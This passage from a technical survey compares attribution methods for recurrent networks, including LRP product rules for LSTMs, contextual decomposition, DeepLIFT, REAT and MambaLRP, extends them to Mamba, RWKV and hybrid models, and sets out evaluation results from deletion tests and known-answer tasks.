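with the constant $c$ chosen to match the actual relevance. The sigmoid never reaches zero, and tanh is zero only at zero, so every root has $u = 0$. The nearest root keeps the gate as it is and sets only the signal's sum to zero. The first-order expansion around a root $(\tilde v, 0)$ is

$$R(v,u) \approx \underbrace{\sigma'(\tilde v)\,\tanh(0)\,c\,(v - \tilde v)}_{\text{gate}} + \underbrace{\sigma(\tilde v)\,\tanh'(0)\,c\,u}_{\text{signal}}$$

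The gate's term is zero because $\tanh(0) = 0$. The nearest root has $\tilde v = v$, and the slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the signal's term is $\sigma(v)\,c\,u$.

The relevance to be divided, however, is $\sigma(v)\,c\,\tanh(u)$, not $\sigma(v)\,c\,u$. The signal's term is therefore 8% too large at $u = 0.5$ and more than twice the correct size at $u = 2$. LRP-all corrects this by giving the signal the correct total. For a standard LSTM, then, the expansion supports the direction of the credit but not its amount. The signal's term equals the relevance exactly if tanh is replaced by a linear function or by a ReLU, which passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

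The argument also depends on the technicality that a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero. A gate of 0.007 is effectively shut, but it isn't a root. If the signal also passes through a sigmoid, there is no root at all, and Arras and colleagues accept that such a cell needs a different rule.

Expanding the same product around a different point gives a different answer. Arjona-Medina and colleagues take a product $x_1 x_2$ of two positive values and expand it around $(a, a)$. The first-order terms are $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. As $a$ shrinks to zero, their ratio approaches $x_1 : x_2$, a proportional split. Both terms also shrink to zero, so only their ratio is useful. (Their preferred rule first rescales both values to lie between 0 and 1.) Deep Taylor decomposition can therefore support either rule, depending on the expansion point, much as IG scores depend on the baseline.

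### Credit in the memory cell

In the update of the cell state, $c_t = i_t z_t + f_t c_{t-1}$, call $p_t = i_t z_t$ the stored contribution of step $t$. For a network that makes one prediction at the end, LRP with LRP-all goes back through a single cell as follows:

1. The relevance of the last cell output $y_T$ goes entirely to the cell state $c_T$, because the output gate gets nothing.
2. The epsilon rule divides the relevance of $c_T$ between the new content $p_T$ and the old content $f_T c_{T-1}$, in proportion to their values.
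3. The share of $p_T$ goes to the cell input $z_T$. From there the epsilon rule divides it between the current input $x_T$ and the previous outputs $y_{T-1}$.
4. The share of the old content goes entirely to $c_{T-1}$, because the forget gate gets nothing.
5. The state $c_{T-1}$ adds this share to whatever arrives through $y_{T-1}$, and the procedure repeats one step earlier.

To see what happens over many steps, assume for now that the cell input depends only on $x_t$, so that no relevance travels through earlier outputs. Without a stabiliser, the share of the old content is

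$$R_{c_{t-1}} = \frac{f_t\, c_{t-1}}{c_t}\, R_{c_t}$$

Dividing both sides by $c_{t-1}$ gives the relevance per unit of content:

$$\frac{R_{c_{t-1}}}{c_{t-1}} = f_t\, \frac{R_{c_t}}{c_t}$$

Each step back multiplies this ratio by one forget gate. The new content of step $t$ has the same relevance per unit as the cell state at that step, so

$$R_{p_t} = p_t \left( \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k \right) \frac{R_{c_T}}{c_T}$$

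The last factor is the same for every step, so an input's relevance is proportional to its stored contribution times the product of all later forget gates.

Suppose an empty cell stores 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 over three steps:

| Step | Stored | Left at the end if $f = 1$ | Share | Left at the end if $f = 0.5$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.05 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30% | 0.3 | 19% |
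| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.2 | 77% |

The lower scores for early steps accurately reflect what the cell holds, since only 0.05 of the original 0.2 remains. But they don't show what caused the loss. A later input that shuts the forget gate and wipes the cell may determine the output, yet LRP-all gives it no credit for doing so. In the earlier example of a cell that keeps a value for 100 steps, LRP-all attributes the whole output to the stored content, compared with 8% under IG.

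In the same cell, the half rule gives half of the old content's relevance to the forget gate at every step back, even if the gate is fully open and changes nothing. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of that relevance is left for the stored content. The half rule is therefore a poor choice for long sequences unless the cell has no forget gate.

In a real LSTM, the cell input also depends on the previous outputs, so LRP-all doesn't ignore context entirely. An early word can still get credit for changing what the LSTM writes into a cell at a later word. In Arras and colleagues' 2017 heatmaps for the class "very negative", "not" and "n't" scored negative before words like "horrible" and positive before words like "funny".

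### The coin game again

Suppose the agent in the three-step game picks up the bag and both coins. The bag opens the input gate of a cell that counts coins and has no forget gate. Each coin adds 1 to the cell, which ends at 2, so each product of gate and signal has a relevance of 1.

| Rule | Bag | Coin 1 | Coin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-all | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half each | 1 | ½ | ½ |

IG gave both of these rows too, each with a different baseline.

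The scores stay the same if the cell counts both coins regardless of the bag and the bag opens the output gate at the end. But other LSTMs with the same returns get different scores. If both the input gate and the output gate depend on the bag, the half rule gives the bag 1½ and each coin ¼. If the network stores the bag and feeds it back as the cell input, and each coin opens the input gate, LRP-all gives the bag 2 and each coin 0.

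LRP therefore violates implementation invariance. Under LRP-all, the credit for an event depends on whether training happened to make it a signal or a gate. That may be acceptable for describing the network's inner workings, but it is harder to accept when the scores serve as rewards. In the full game, LRP-all indeed gave the moneybag no credit.

### LSTMs altered to make credit traceable

Another approach is to change the LSTM before training so that fewer awkward cases arise. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use this cell for LRP:

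$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
y_t &= o_t \odot a_h \tanh(c_t) && \text{cell output}
\end{aligned}
$$

The constants $a_g$ and $a_h$ set the scale and lie between 1 and 4. The cell state starts at zero, and because $\tanh(0) = 0$, the cell outputs zero to the rest of the network while its state is zero.

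The forget gate has gone, which is the same as fixing it at 1. The product of forget gates then drops out, and equal stored contributions get equal relevance however old they are:

$$R_{z_t} = \frac{i_t z_t}{\sum_{\tau} i_\tau z_\tau}\, R_{y_T}$$

The price is that a cell can no longer discard information that is out of date.

The cell input uses a sigmoid instead of tanh, so every contribution to the cell is positive. Contributions can't cancel, and the cell never produces pairs of scores like 300 and −299. But the cell's content can only grow, so the network needs to subtract a second cell's value to represent a quantity that falls. The sigmoid also removes the root that the Taylor argument for LRP-all depends on.

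The gates no longer receive the external input, and the cell input no longer receives the outputs of other cells. External information can therefore enter a cell only through the cell input, and its relevance can flow back only along that path. But a gate can't respond to an event until one step later. A word such as "not" can change how much of the next word's cell input the input gate lets through, but it can't change the cell input itself.

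Positive contributions make the cell drift, because even a step on which nothing happens adds a little to it. With $a_g = 2$, a bias of 0 and an open input gate, an uneventful step adds 1, so the cell reaches 100 after 100 such steps. Negative biases reduce this drift. With a cell-input bias of −5, the same 100 steps add 1.3, and also giving the input gate a bias of −4 cuts that to about 0.02. A possible drawback is that weak events also add very little, because they have to overcome the bias first. The output gate may also have a negative bias, but its purpose is to let the network use different cells at different times.

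Even with these changes, the network can still use gates to carry information. For example, one cell can record that the agent picked up the bag and, from the next step on, open another cell's input gate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that giving no relevance to gates the network uses "may lead to inconsistencies". If the rule gives the gate a share of the relevance, that share passes back through the previous outputs to the cell that recorded the pickup, and from there to the step when the agent picked up the bag.

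A simpler version also drops the output gate, so the effect of one step no longer depends on whether a later input opens the gate. Each cell then has to output its content at every step, even before that content is useful.

The simplest version has no gates:

$$c_t = c_{t-1} + a_g\,\sigma(W_z x_t + b_z), \qquad y_t = a_h \tanh(c_t)$$

The final cell state is then a plain sum with one term for each step, so no product rule is needed. Shuffling the steps doesn't change this sum, so the network could use their order only if the inputs themselves encoded it. This casts doubt on Arras and colleagues' argument that the network can still solve sequential problems because different cells can learn biases that specialise in different time steps. In the coin game, for example, such a network couldn't tell a coin picked up before the bag from one picked up after it unless each input also recorded whether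 the agent already had the bag.

Arras and colleagues leave for later a proper study of how much predictive power the altered cells lose in practice. They expect these cells to solve many of the same problems, though perhaps with more memory cells.

### Contextual decomposition

LRP has to divide the credit for an interaction among single inputs. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, avoid this by scoring phrases. Their method, contextual decomposition, takes a phrase and splits every state of the LSTM into two parts:

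$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the cell output (the $y_t$ of the earlier equations). $\beta_t$ is the part of $h_t$ that comes from the phrase alone, and $\gamma_t$ is the part that comes from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and its context. The cell state is split the same way. The phrase's score is the part of the final output that comes from $\beta_T$.

When a gate multiplies a cell input, the product also has to be split between $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Suppose an input gate of 0.9 consists of 0.6 from the phrase and 0.3 from the context, and a cell input of 0.9 consists of 0.5 from the phrase and 0.4 from the context. Their product is 0.81. The phrase alone contributes $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ of this, which goes to $\beta$. The other 0.51 involves the context and goes to $\gamma$.

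A gate isn't really a sum of contributions, because the sigmoid acts on all of them together. Murdoch and colleagues therefore add the terms one at a time, record how much each changes the result and average over the possible orders. For tanh with two terms, the contribution of $y_1$ is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

The average has at most four terms, so it is quick to compute, but the whole procedure has to run again for every phrase.

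In an idealised coin game without biases, where the bag acts through the input gate, the bag and each coin score 0 on their own. The bag and the first coin together score 1, and all three pickups together score 2. These scores describe the interaction directly, which one number per input can't do, but the scores for single inputs don't sum to the output. In the phrase "used to be my favorite" from an online business review, the method scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the other methods compared rated "favorite" as neutral or negative.

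Contextual decomposition still depends on how the network is built. Murdoch and colleagues leave the output gate whole because splitting it didn't improve their results. If the bag acts through the output gate, the two coins score 2 without the bag. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) generalises the method by letting the user choose which of the 15 interactions that appear when the forget and input gates are multiplied out count as part of the phrase.

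### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, passes credit backwards as LRP does, but it explains the difference between the network's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input, which is like the baseline in IG. It runs the network on the reference input and records the value of every unit. The contributions to a unit must sum to the difference between its actual value and its reference value. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes the later version of DeepLIFT, which keeps this principle.

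For a product $x_1 x_2$ with reference values $x_1^0$ and $x_2^0$ and differences $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the change is

$$x_1 x_2 - x_1^0 x_2^0 = x_2^0\,\delta_1 + x_1^0\,\delta_2 + \delta_1 \delta_2$$

The first term clearly belongs to $x_1$ and the second to $x_2$. The last is the interaction, and the 2016 version of DeepLIFT gives half of it to each factor:

$$C_1 = \delta_1\left(x_2^0 + \tfrac12 \delta_2\right), \qquad C_2 = \delta_2\left(x_1^0 + \tfrac12 \delta_1\right)$$

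If both reference values are zero, this is the half rule. But a gate's reference value is rarely zero, since a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is zero. Suppose a gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its signal rises from 0 to 2. The product rises from 0 to 1.8, of which the gate gets 0.4 and the signal 1.4. A gate that stays at its reference value gets no credit, as under LRP-all. This seems more sensible than giving gates a fixed share. For a single product, IG gives the same result.

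Some results reported as DeepLIFT don't use this split. Poerner and colleagues treat gates as weights in their LSTM version, so the gates get no credit.

### REAT

Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, start from the way a recurrent network updates its state. Their method, REAT, writes the update as

$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$$

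where $\alpha_t$ is the fraction of the old state that the network keeps and $\tilde h_t$ is what step $t$ adds. Applying this repeatedly gives the score of step $t$ for an output with weights $w$:

$$R_t = w \cdot \left[ \left(h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}\right) \odot \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} \alpha_k \right]$$

This is again a contribution times a product of later gates. REAT needs only a forward pass, which computes every quantity in the formula. A phrase's score is exactly the sum of its words' scores, so REAT, unlike contextual decomposition, doesn't separate out interactions. It also gives each word credit for everything added at its step, even if an earlier word changed what was added. In "not good", for example, "not" affects what the network stores when it processes "good", but that effect is credited to "good".

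In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), the update has precisely this form, and $\alpha_t$ is one of the gates. In an LSTM, Du and colleagues have to approximate it by

$$\alpha_t = \frac{f_t \odot o_t}{o_{t-1}}$$

which leaves out the tanh between the cell state and the output. The error can be large. Suppose a cell holds 3, the output gate stays at 1, and a step halves the content to 1.5 without adding anything. The cell's output falls only from 0.995 to 0.905, because tanh is nearly flat there. REAT expects it to fall to 0.498 and credits the step with the other 0.41, although the step stored nothing. Checking the sum of the scores wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the terms cancel in such a way that the total is correct for any choice of $\alpha_t$.

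Cell decomposition, an earlier method by Murdoch and Szlam, avoids this error. As Poerner and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies each cell state by all later forget gates before applying the tanh and the final output gate. A step's score is the difference between the results for its own cell state and the previous one. In the example both results are $\tanh(1.5)$, so the step that stored nothing scores zero.

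## Do these methods work on newer recurrent networks such as Mamba and xLSTM?

Mamba is the best-known selective state-space model, a kind of recurrent network built for long sequences. Each of its layers keeps a state $h_t$ and updates it by

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

A Mamba layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current input, using the selection mechanism that *Mamba* (2023) introduced. $A_t$ holds the memory's decay factors, which lie between 0 and 1, and acts like an LSTM's forget gate. $B_t$ and $C_t$ control what enters and leaves the memory. Unlike an LSTM's gates, these coefficients aren't computed from the layer's own previous output. Given these coefficients, the update is linear, with no tanh between the stored content and the output.

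That should make credit easier to trace, but the state update is only one part of a Mamba block. A short convolution first mixes each token (a word or piece of a word) with the few preceding tokens, and the result passes through the SiLU activation, $x\,\sigma(x)$, before reaching the state update. Another gate then multiplies the update's output. A model stacks dozens of these blocks.

### Where gradient times input breaks down

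In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) applied gradient times input to the Mamba block and found three places where the total relevance changed during the backward pass.

The first is SiLU. Suppose its output is added directly to the prediction. For an input of 2, the output is 1.76, but gradient times input assigns a score of 2.18. For an input of −2, the output is −0.24, but the score is +0.18, which has the wrong sign.

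In the state update, the gradient gives $x_t$ credit for its content and additional credit for its effect on $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. At the output gate, the block multiplies the state-space output $z_A$ by a gate value $z_B$, which doubles the total credit, as in the coin game.

MambaLRP repairs all three by treating some factors as constants during the backward pass. With square brackets around whatever counts as constant, the block becomes

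$$
\begin{aligned}
y &= x\,[\sigma(x)] && \text{SiLU}\\
h_t &= [A_t]\,h_{t-1} + [B_t]\,x_t, \quad y_t = [C_t]\,h_t && \text{state update}\\
y &= \tfrac12\, z_A z_B + \tfrac12\,[z_A z_B] && \text{output gate}
\end{aligned}
$$

The brackets remove derivatives without changing any value in the forward pass. Gradient times input on the modified network then gives the scores in one forward and one backward pass. It is exact for SiLU and the state update because both are now linear in the terms that aren't held constant. At the output gate, the factor of ½ cancels the doubling. The sum of the scores still differs slightly from the output because of biases.

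To test faithfulness, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues masked the inputs step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's output. A larger area indicates more faithful scores. The competing methods included MambaAttr, an attention-based method from *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024).

| Method | Film reviews, Mamba-2.8B | Medical biographies, Mamba-2.8B | Images, Vim-S |
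|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| MambaAttr | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| LRP without the three repairs | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

Gradient times input did worse than random scores in all three columns. Integrated gradients (IG) did better, but it used only 30 points on the path, so its figures may be too low.

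Repairing the state update matters most. In a separate experiment, leaving out this repair lowered the score on film reviews from 1.978 to 0.577 and the score on images from 4.715 to 0.144. Leaving out the SiLU repair lowered the scores only slightly, to 1.943 and 4.618.

### Comparison with LRP-all

Treating $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants is the same idea as LRP-all, the rule that gives an LSTM's gates no relevance. With both methods, an input that erases the memory gets no relevance for erasing it.

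At the output gate, though, MambaLRP uses the half rule, which did much worse than LRP-all in Arras and colleagues' tests on LSTMs. On Mamba, the half rule did better. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead treated the gate as a constant, as LRP-all does, the faithfulness score fell from 1.978 to 1.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 3.592 on images. Leaving the relevance doubled scored higher than treating the gate as a constant (1.721 and 4.022), so a rule that conserves relevance can be less faithful than one that doesn't.

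Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say the half rule better preserves the direction of the gradient. The type of gate probably matters too. Mamba's output gate is a SiLU, which has no upper limit and can be slightly negative, so it can carry content much as a signal does. It is also zero when its input is zero, so the Taylor argument for LRP-all, which requires a gate that never reaches zero, doesn't apply. The gate also sits outside the memory loop, so the half rule doesn't halve the credit at every time step the way it does at an LSTM's forget gate.

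The credit still depends on how the network computes its answer. In the coin game, a first Mamba layer could store information about the bag and pass it to a second. If the bag then controls $B_t$ in the second layer, an idealised MambaLRP gives the bag 0 and each coin 1. If it controls the output gate instead, the bag gets 1 and each coin ½.

### Rewriting the recurrence as attention

In a transformer, a table of attention weights records how much each position takes from every other. Many explanation methods for transformers start from this table. Mamba has no such table, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* shows how to calculate one by unrolling the state update:

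$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k \right) B_j$$

For example, if the state is a single number, $B$ and $C$ are always 1, and every decay factor is 0.5, then the weights of the three inputs in the third output are 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend the table to the rest of the block. A convolution is already a matrix, $M$. The sigmoid inside SiLU multiplies each position by a number, so it becomes a diagonal matrix $Z$, and the output gate likewise becomes a diagonal matrix $W$. The whole block is then

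$$y = Hx, \qquad H = W \alpha Z M$$

if we leave out biases and the layers that don't mix positions. Zimerman and colleagues derive similar matrices for Mamba-2, for Griffin (a design that combines recurrence with attention) and for RWKV, another family of recurrent language models.

This gives one matrix for every channel of every layer, which is too many to look at. To get one score per input, Zimerman and colleagues take the row for the position where the model makes its prediction, which is a special class token for images and the last token for text. They combine the layers either with attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' matrices together, or with a method that also weights the matrices by gradients.

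The larger matrices improved results in two tests on ImageNet photos. In the first, Zimerman and colleagues masked the most relevant pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. The gradient-weighted method scored 11.4 with the larger matrices and 16.6 with the old ones, while its counterpart for a vision transformer scored 15.4. The second test used the scores to separate the object from the background. The larger matrices gave the correct label for 79.6% of pixels, compared with 74.7% for the old matrices and 79.3% for the transformer. Leaving the convolution out of $H$ reduced the 79.6% to 70.0%. But this test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a classifier may be using the background.

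On language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, the new matrices improved on the old ones by about 2% in one masking test and 10 to 13% in another. It isn't clear how the new matrices compare with MambaLRP, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested only the old ones.

These matrices have two problems as attributions. Each entry is a weight, so a token can have a large entry even if its content is close to zero and it contributes almost nothing. The matrix also treats the gates as fixed, so, like LRP-all, it doesn't show which inputs set them.

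*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) derives a matrix of the same kind for RWKV-6. Its entries combine the accumulated decay with a measure of how well the current token matches the earlier one. The study uses the matrix to compare a 1.6-billion-parameter model with six transformers.

Viewing a recurrent network as a form of attention seems to suit these networks better than it suits LSTMs. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) found that linear recurrent networks with multiplicative gates can learn to behave as attention layers, while trained LSTMs and GRUs did not.

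### From weights to contributions

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) deals with the first problem by multiplying each weight by the content it applies to. For each pair of positions $i$ and $j$, this gives a vector that represents the part of the output at $i$ that came from token $j$. The simplest score is the length of that vector.

LaTIM's split is only approximate, because the SiLU activation acts on a mixture of neighbouring tokens and LaTIM applies it to each token's part separately. Pitorro and Treviso retrained a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters without SiLU, which made the split exact. This hardly changed the quality of the scores or of the translations (83.3, compared with 83.6 for a model that kept SiLU and had the same extra training), so the approximation may not matter much in practice.

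They then trained tiny models, with 13 million parameters, to repeat a string of 50 tokens. In this task it is fairly clear which inputs matter, since each copied token should depend on the original token or its close neighbours. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, LaTIM scored between 0.85 and 0.88 on Mamba, depending on the version, while MambaLRP scored 0.40. On Mamba-2, which MambaLRP doesn't cover, LaTIM scored 0.98.

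Translation gave a different result. Pitorro and Treviso compared the scores with human word alignments for German and English, using Mamba models with 130 and 370 million parameters. MambaLRP had error rates of 0.50 and 0.47, compared with 0.68 and 0.69 for the LaTIM version that covers the whole model. LaTIM did slightly better than MambaLRP when it used only its best layer (0.46 and 0.44), but identifying that layer requires the correct alignments. A translation model also may not rely on the words that a person would align, so the copying result is stronger evidence, though it comes from very small models.

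### First frames in video

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses the unrolled recurrence to explain VideoMamba, which classifies short videos. It calculates what each piece of each frame contributed to the final state, then estimates how much that contribution changed the score for the predicted class. The calculation is exact within a block, but the estimate ignores how later blocks transform the result. Because READ needs no backward pass and can discard each block's data as it goes, it used only 0.06 GB of extra memory, compared with 7.01 GB for a fast version of MambaLRP.

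VideoMamba reads each video in both directions. In the backward direction, the first frame comes just before the position where the classifier reads the state, so its content has had little time to decay. On 300 clips from Kinetics-400, a dataset of human action videos, MambaLRP gave the first frame its highest score in 67% of clips, compared with 28% for READ and about 6% expected by chance.

Trędowicz and colleagues call this a bias, but some of it could be accurate if the network does rely more on the last frame it read. READ also divides each frame's score by a measure of how easily information at that position could reach the final state, so part of its improvement follows from that division.

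Masking whole frames gives a more independent comparison. READ clearly beat MambaLRP on one dataset (0.298 to 0.253), barely beat it on Kinetics-400 (0.144 to 0.139), and lost on the third (0.154 to 0.184). For regions within frames, MambaLRP did better on all three datasets. IG did worse than both methods throughout.

On instructional videos with marked steps, the frame READ scored highest fell inside the right step in 53 to 59% of clips, depending on model size. For MambaLRP, the figure was 47 to 50%, about the same as for random scores (44 to 52%).

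### Hybrid language models and xLSTM

Hybrid models need a method that can follow credit through both attention and recurrent memory. In Qwen3.5, the recurrent layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Their memory is a matrix $S_t$ that stores values under keys:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + k_t u_t^\top, \qquad u_t = \beta_t (v_t - r_t)$$

Here $k_t$ is the key, $v_t$ is the new value, and $r_t$ is the value the decayed memory already holds for that key. The gate $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the memory the layer keeps, and $\beta_t$ controls how much it writes. The layer writes only the difference between $v_t$ and $r_t$, so a token's contribution depends on what earlier tokens wrote.

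*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model twice on the same response, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then passes the difference in the response's log-probability back through the network, using the average slope between the two runs in place of the derivative. When both factors of a product change, each gets half of the interaction, as in the 2016 version of DeepLIFT. The token scores sum to the total difference. Unlike in MambaLRP's state update, a gate gets credit if its value differs between the runs, so a token can get credit for controlling the memory.

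Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3.5-9B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. On this model, they compared it only with FlashTrace, a method for tracing long responses back to the prompt. DeltaTrace did better on 9 of the 13 tasks in a standard deletion test. The test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference, which probably helps DeltaTrace.

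DeltaTrace also did better at finding the passages that contain the answer. On 48 questions that require combining facts, its top-scoring sentences, limited to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact in 96% of cases, compared with 58% for FlashTrace. But when the model had to look up eight items at once, the top 10% of tokens contained only 15% of the relevant ones, compared with about 10% for random scores. These results are for the whole model, so they don't show how well DeltaTrace handles the recurrent layers in particular.

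Qwen3.5-9B is by far the largest model with recurrent layers in any of these tests. The Mamba language models had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

Writing new LRP rules for every architecture is slow, so Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. These covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 architectures, including Mamba. This shows that LRP can run on Mamba without special code, but they tested faithfulness only on networks that aren't recurrent.

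None of the tests described above included xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of the LSTM. Pitorro and Treviso expect that LaTIM could be adapted to mLSTM, one of xLSTM's two types of memory cell, because its update is also linear once the gates are known, but they didn't try it.

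## Do the scores match the right answer when it is known?

Nobody knows the correct attribution scores for an ordinary network and input, so researchers test a method's scores indirectly. One way is a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring inputs and measures how much the prediction changes. If the scores are faithful, the prediction should change more than it does after random deletions. Another way is to design a task where the researchers know in advance which inputs matter, then check whether those inputs get the scores they should.

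Deletion tests work on any network and any data, but they create unnatural inputs. Removing the three most important words from a sentence often leaves it ungrammatical, and no living patient would have a hospital record in which blood pressure falls to zero for an hour. The change in the prediction may then show only how the network responds to unnatural inputs. Deletion tests also favour methods that also work by deletion, such as occlusion.

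A task with a known answer can leave the inputs intact, but the network may solve it in a way the designers didn't intend. Suppose one class of time series is marked with a spike. The spike also raises the average of the whole series, and a network might learn to use the average. A method that spreads credit over every step would then be right but would score badly on the test. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, point out that such tests assume the network uses all of the planted features and nothing else, which nobody can guarantee. They avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand, as Hao had already done for LSTMs.

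### Deleting words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on the five-class LSTM for film reviews. They used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and scored every word for its contribution to the correct class. In correctly classified sentences, they deleted up to five words, starting with the highest-scoring one, expecting accuracy to fall. In misclassified sentences, they started with the lowest-scoring word, expecting accuracy to rise, because low scores should mark the words that count against the correct class.

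Occlusion, LRP-all and contextual decomposition were the best at finding words that supported the correct class, followed by gradient times input. The other three LRP rules were hardly better than random deletion.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) use a version of this test with up to three deletions and give each method a single score. On their scale, 0 is the effect of deleting inputs at random, and 100 is the effect of deleting inputs chosen by the version of occlusion that measures the change in the class's probability.

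| Method | Deleting words that support the correct class | Deleting words that oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (probability) | 100 | 100 |
| LRP-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion (raw class score) | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared plain gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP-prop | 15 | 11 |
| LRP-abs | −1 | −1 |
| LRP-half | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion is a good baseline because it measures nearly the same thing as the test, one word at a time. LRP-all comes close to occlusion in the first column with a single backward pass. The differences among the top four methods in that column are too small to rank them reliably, since the standard deviations go up to 16.

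LRP-all seems to do much worse in the second column, as does occlusion when it uses the raw class score. The raw score leaves out the other four classes, while accuracy depends on which class scores highest. LRP-all also explains the raw score, so its 49 probably reflects the choice of output more than the method. The squared gradient fails because it is never negative, so its lowest scores go to unimportant words rather than to words that count against the class.

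An earlier deletion test by Ancona and colleagues, also on an LSTM for sentiment, gave a different ranking. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients (IG) tied for first, ahead of LRP. But Ancona and colleagues passed relevance through the gates with ordinary gradients, which breaks conservation, so Arras and colleagues consider the LRP results inconclusive. An LRP result on an LSTM means little unless we know which product rule was used.

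### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues trained tiny LSTMs to do arithmetic, a task where the right scores are known. Each step of a sequence contains one random number, in either the first or the second of two slots. Exactly two steps have their number in the first slot. The network has to add those two numbers, or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. If the numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the subtraction network should output 0.3, and the right scores are 0.9 and −0.6, with zero for every other step.

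For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs, each with a single memory cell and 17 trainable parameters. All of them had very small errors. The scores were computed on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table shows what share of the scores (ignoring their signs) went to the two relevant numbers, and how closely the scores followed the numbers' values in subtraction.

| Method | Share, addition | Share, subtraction | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number |
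|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 100% | 100% | 1 | −1 |
| LRP-all | 100% | 99% | 0.985 | −0.993 |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 98% | 0.979 | −0.988 |
| Contextual decomposition | 100% | 49% | −0.259 | −0.500 |
| Occlusion | 100% | 25% | 0.990 | −0.690 |
| LRP-half | 54% | 42% | 0.077 | −0.289 |
| LRP-abs | 18% | 15% | 0.012 | −0.230 |
| LRP-prop | 18% | 15% | 0.031 | −0.084 |

Spreading the scores evenly over all steps would give the two numbers about 15%, so LRP-abs and LRP-prop can't find them at all in subtraction.

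Addition is the easier task because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. In subtraction, the network needs its gates to remember which number came first. Occlusion and contextual decomposition fail on subtraction, although both did well on the film reviews. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because the network was trained only on sequences with two relevant numbers, so removing one produces an unfamiliar sequence. A deletion test could hardly have revealed this problem, since it changes the inputs in the same way. Arras and colleagues suspect that contextual decomposition fails because its linear split is inaccurate when gates are close to 0 or 1.

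LRP-all is the only method that did well on both the reviews and the arithmetic. But the arithmetic test suits it because, with one memory cell and these particular tasks, the numbers have to enter through the cell input, which is where LRP-all assigns the credit. Arras and colleagues give no figures for how much worse it does with more cells. They also warn that if an addition task uses only positive numbers, the gates can end up storing them. They therefore treat the arithmetic test as a minimum requirement. A method that fails it is probably a poor choice for LSTMs, but one that passes may still fail on a harder task.

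IG took no part in these experiments, because it had already lost to contextual decomposition in one study and to LRP-all in another.

### Finding the right sentence and the right noun

Poerner and colleagues, whose study found that IG did worse than LRP-all, wanted known answers for ordinary text. For their first test, they made hybrid documents by splitting newsgroup posts or online reviews into sentences, shuffling the sentences and joining them ten at a time. Each sentence stays intact, although the document as a whole makes no sense. If a network classifies the document as a post about electronics, the highest-scoring word should be in a sentence that came from an electronics post.

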